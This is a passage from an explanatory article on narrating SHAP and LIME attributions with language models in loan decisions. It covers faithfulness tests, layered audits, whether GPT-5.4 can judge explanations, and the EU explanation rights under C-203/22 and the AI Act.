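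Their paper is a position paper, and they acknowledge that the prompts still need testing. The prompts also don't supply the facts needed to answer them. A narrator with only a SHAP table would have to invent LIME's result, and even with both tables it might invent the reason for the difference.

Suh and colleagues also suggest raising the language model's temperature to get more varied accounts of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different decision. The variety could help a reader think of alternatives, but it would come from the language model and would not indicate how uncertain the underlying numbers are.

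For our applicant, LIME with raw features gives −0.20 for income and +0.05 for the loan, per standard deviation. A narrator that received this next to the SHAP values might report that the methods disagree about income, although they only answer different questions. If the system passes on that reason too, the narrator can write:

> The model gives this applicant a risk score of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the average applicant. According to SHAP, the applicant's below-average income of 56,000 and above-average loan of 13,000 both raised the score. According to a second method, LIME, which estimates the effect of small changes, a higher income or a smaller loan would lower the score.

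The two facts that seemed to conflict are compatible, and the one from LIME is probably more useful to the applicant. Most real disagreements will be harder to explain because complex models have interactions and related features. If nobody can explain a disagreement, the narration should leave out the disputed claim or state that the methods conflict.

### Choosing an attribution by a test

Another approach is to compute several attributions and narrate the one that scores best on a faithfulness test. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat system that does this automatically. The system computes five candidates, one with Kernel SHAP and four with LIME at different neighbourhood widths.

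For each candidate attribution, TalkToModel adds a little random noise to the highest-ranked feature 10,000 times and records the average size of the change in the model's prediction. It repeats this with the top two features, then the top three, and so on up to half of all the features, and adds up the results. It selects the candidate with the largest total, because noise in important features should change the prediction most. When totals differ by less than 0.01, it selects the candidate whose ranking changes least under small changes to the input.

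This should filter out attributions that miss the important features, but the test only uses the features' ranking by absolute size. An attribution with every sign reversed would get the same score as the original, and a narration based on it would get every direction wrong.

The test also favours the kind of number LIME produces. For the earlier applicant with an income of 56,000 and a loan of 20,000, SHAP ranked the loan first and LIME ranked income first, and both rankings were correct. If the noise is proportional to each feature's spread, noise in income changes the risk more, so LIME's ranking scores higher. SHAP's lower score means only that its ranking is worse for predicting the effect of small changes.

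Choosing a method case by case also has drawbacks. One applicant may get a SHAP explanation and the next a LIME explanation that uses similar words for different quantities. The noise test is also slow, taking about 400,000 model evaluations per case for a model with 16 features.

Slack and colleagues tested the whole system on 45 healthcare workers, with questions such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular prediction. The workers correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 66.1% of those they completed with a dashboard. This shows that people could get answers more easily from TalkToModel than from the dashboard. But no group used TalkToModel without the selection step, so the study doesn't show that selection made the answers more faithful.

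TalkToModel uses templates to word its answers. Nguyen and colleagues later replaced its conversational part with a language model and left the explanations unchanged, so a selection step can work with either templates or a language model.

### Using a model that shows its own contributions

A lender can avoid sampling noise and the choice between SHAP and LIME by using a model simple enough to read directly. The simple loan formula is additive, meaning it sums a separate term for each feature. Each term is a straight line, which a generalised additive model replaces with a curve. The lender can then read the exact contribution of an applicant's income off the income curve.

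Such a model can also list an interaction separately. In the version of the loan formula with a penalty, SHAP gave income +0.25 and the loan +0.15. The lender could instead list +0.20 for income, +0.10 for the loan and +0.10 for the combination. Both lists total 0.40, but only the second shows that the penalty depends on the combination. Pan and colleagues preferred this kind of breakdown to SHAP partly because SHAP splits interactions among the individual features.

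A simpler model may be less accurate, since Slack and colleagues note that black-box models are often more flexible and accurate. Pan and colleagues' data gives some idea of what a simpler model might lose. Single-feature terms reproduced 68% of the variation in the output of their black-box estimator, and adding one interaction raised this to 74%. They think part of the remaining 26% is noise.

Several problems remain even with a perfectly readable model. Each contribution still depends on the chosen zero point. In the simple formula, an income of 40,000 contributes +0.20 compared with the average income but −0.40 compared with no income. The model could still use a loan's grade but not the old default that lowered it. A narrator can also misreport an exact number as easily as an estimated one.

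### False reassurance and ignored caveats

If narrations mention disagreement between methods, readers may take agreement as proof that the explanation is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results, described earlier, are a reason not to, since methods that share an unsuitable baseline can share its faults.

A narration should mention any conflict between SHAP and LIME that affects its claims, but it shouldn't present their agreement as confirmation. The lender can check a claim that a change would help by running the model with that change. For our applicant, one run with an income of 61,000 gives a risk of 0.32, which confirms that earning 5,000 more would lower the score, whatever SHAP and LIME return.

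Another objection is that caveats lengthen the prose and people may ignore them. There is little direct evidence on this for narrations, but some of it is discouraging. In one experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, language models standing in for readers judged how far off a forecast was. Adding SHAP values and the forecasting model's typical errors raised their average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5, even though the error figures should have worked as a caveat. Their accuracy rose only from 35.8% to 41.7%, which could be chance.

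Making people stop and think can work better. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, such interventions helped people make correct decisions when an AI was wrong, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

In the loan example, most of the improvement came from changing the claims rather than adding warnings. The original narration has 31 words, and the version with a baseline and only the stable directions has 35. Leaving out the ranking protects even readers who would skip a warning at the end. LIME's result adds another 24 words, which the lender could put in the loan officer's file if the applicant doesn't need them.

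### Checking each layer separately

Pan and colleagues' study, from August 2026, is also a useful model for an audit. They trained a language model with about two billion active parameters to imitate a statistical estimator and explain its results. Their audit has four layers:

- The contributions must add up to the stated estimate, and every number in the prose must match the breakdown.
- The features that the narration cites must be ones that really matter.
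- The recommendation must be correct.
- The narration must not recommend a course of action to people whom it would harm.

Real data can't reveal which features truly matter, so they simulated people with 21 features, only three of which affected how much a person benefited. In one condition, the language model learned from explanations of the true effects. In the other, it learned from explanations of effects that the estimator had inferred from data. These are the averages over five repetitions, in a version where 72.5% of people benefited:

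| Measure | True effects | Estimated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrations that match their own numbers | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cited features that don't affect the benefit | 0% | 26.3% |
| Harmed people whom the model advised to take part | 2.8% | 36.5% |

Checking the prose against the numbers gave the same result in both conditions, although a quarter of the features cited in one condition were irrelevant. The explanations the language model learned from already had an irrelevant-feature rate of 24.9%, so nearly all of the error came from the estimator. The rate varied widely between repetitions.

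The 26.3% can't be read as an error rate for attributions, because the estimator may have come to rely on irrelevant features, and an explanation that names them would then be faithful to it. The condition with true effects tests the attribution method more cleanly, because the method was explaining a known formula, and there it led to no irrelevant citations. SHAP would need its own test, since the study used a different method.

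A lender could adapt this design. It can compare the prose with the attribution for every narration. It can compare the attribution with the underlying model by rerunning the model with changed inputs, or by trying the attribution method on a formula the lender wrote itself. Testing whether the model is right about the world is a separate task that requires real outcomes or simulated data with known causes.

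Passing the check on the prose guarantees little by itself. On real data about 1,834 American students, 98.8% of narrations passed. Yet the estimator had advised against the mathematics course for 34 of those students, and the language model recommended it to all 34. The sample narration that Pan and colleagues print also omits an unexplained remainder of 0.020, which appears in the table. The contributions in the prose bring the total to 0.195, but the stated estimate is 0.215. The omitted remainder is larger than one of the effects that the narration describes.

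### Whether a language model can judge an attribution

Asking a language model whether an attribution is good would be much easier. *XAI-Arena*, from September 2026, tested this with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 received the explanation, the prediction, a description of the task, the type of model and the name of the explanation method, but it could not run the model. It rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning.

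For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared these faithfulness ratings with a deletion test and found almost no relationship (rank correlation −0.13). The ratings correlated much more strongly, at up to 0.75, with how stable the attributions were under small changes to the input. But SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also received higher ratings, so the correlation may simply reflect a bias towards SHAP. The judge was not blinded to the method, and differences between the five methods in the study accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings.

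The low correlation means there is little reason to trust the ratings as a measure of faithfulness. It doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, because deletion tests have their own faults.

Ratings by 48 people agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4's (rank correlation 0.69), but they covered only four explanations of one customer's case, each rated on eight qualities, and the participants couldn't inspect the model either. The result suggests that a language model can roughly predict how people will rate an explanation, but such ratings are closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

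### What EU law requires an explanation to be true to

An explanation that is true only to a SHAP table may not satisfy EU law, which is concerned with the decision itself. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

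Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that an Austrian court ordered a company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a woman's data. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that the company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm to do this. The CJEU also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find that out by rerunning the model with changed data, but not from SHAP values alone.

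Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. For a refused loan, the main elements would presumably include the threshold and anything a loan officer contributed, neither of which is in a SHAP table.

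The ruling in C-203/22 interprets the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so it doesn't depend on when the AI Act's rules start to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. It is therefore unclear whether a refused loan applicant can already rely on Article 86. That article applies only to decisions that involve high-risk systems, but it is in a different chapter from the requirements for those systems.
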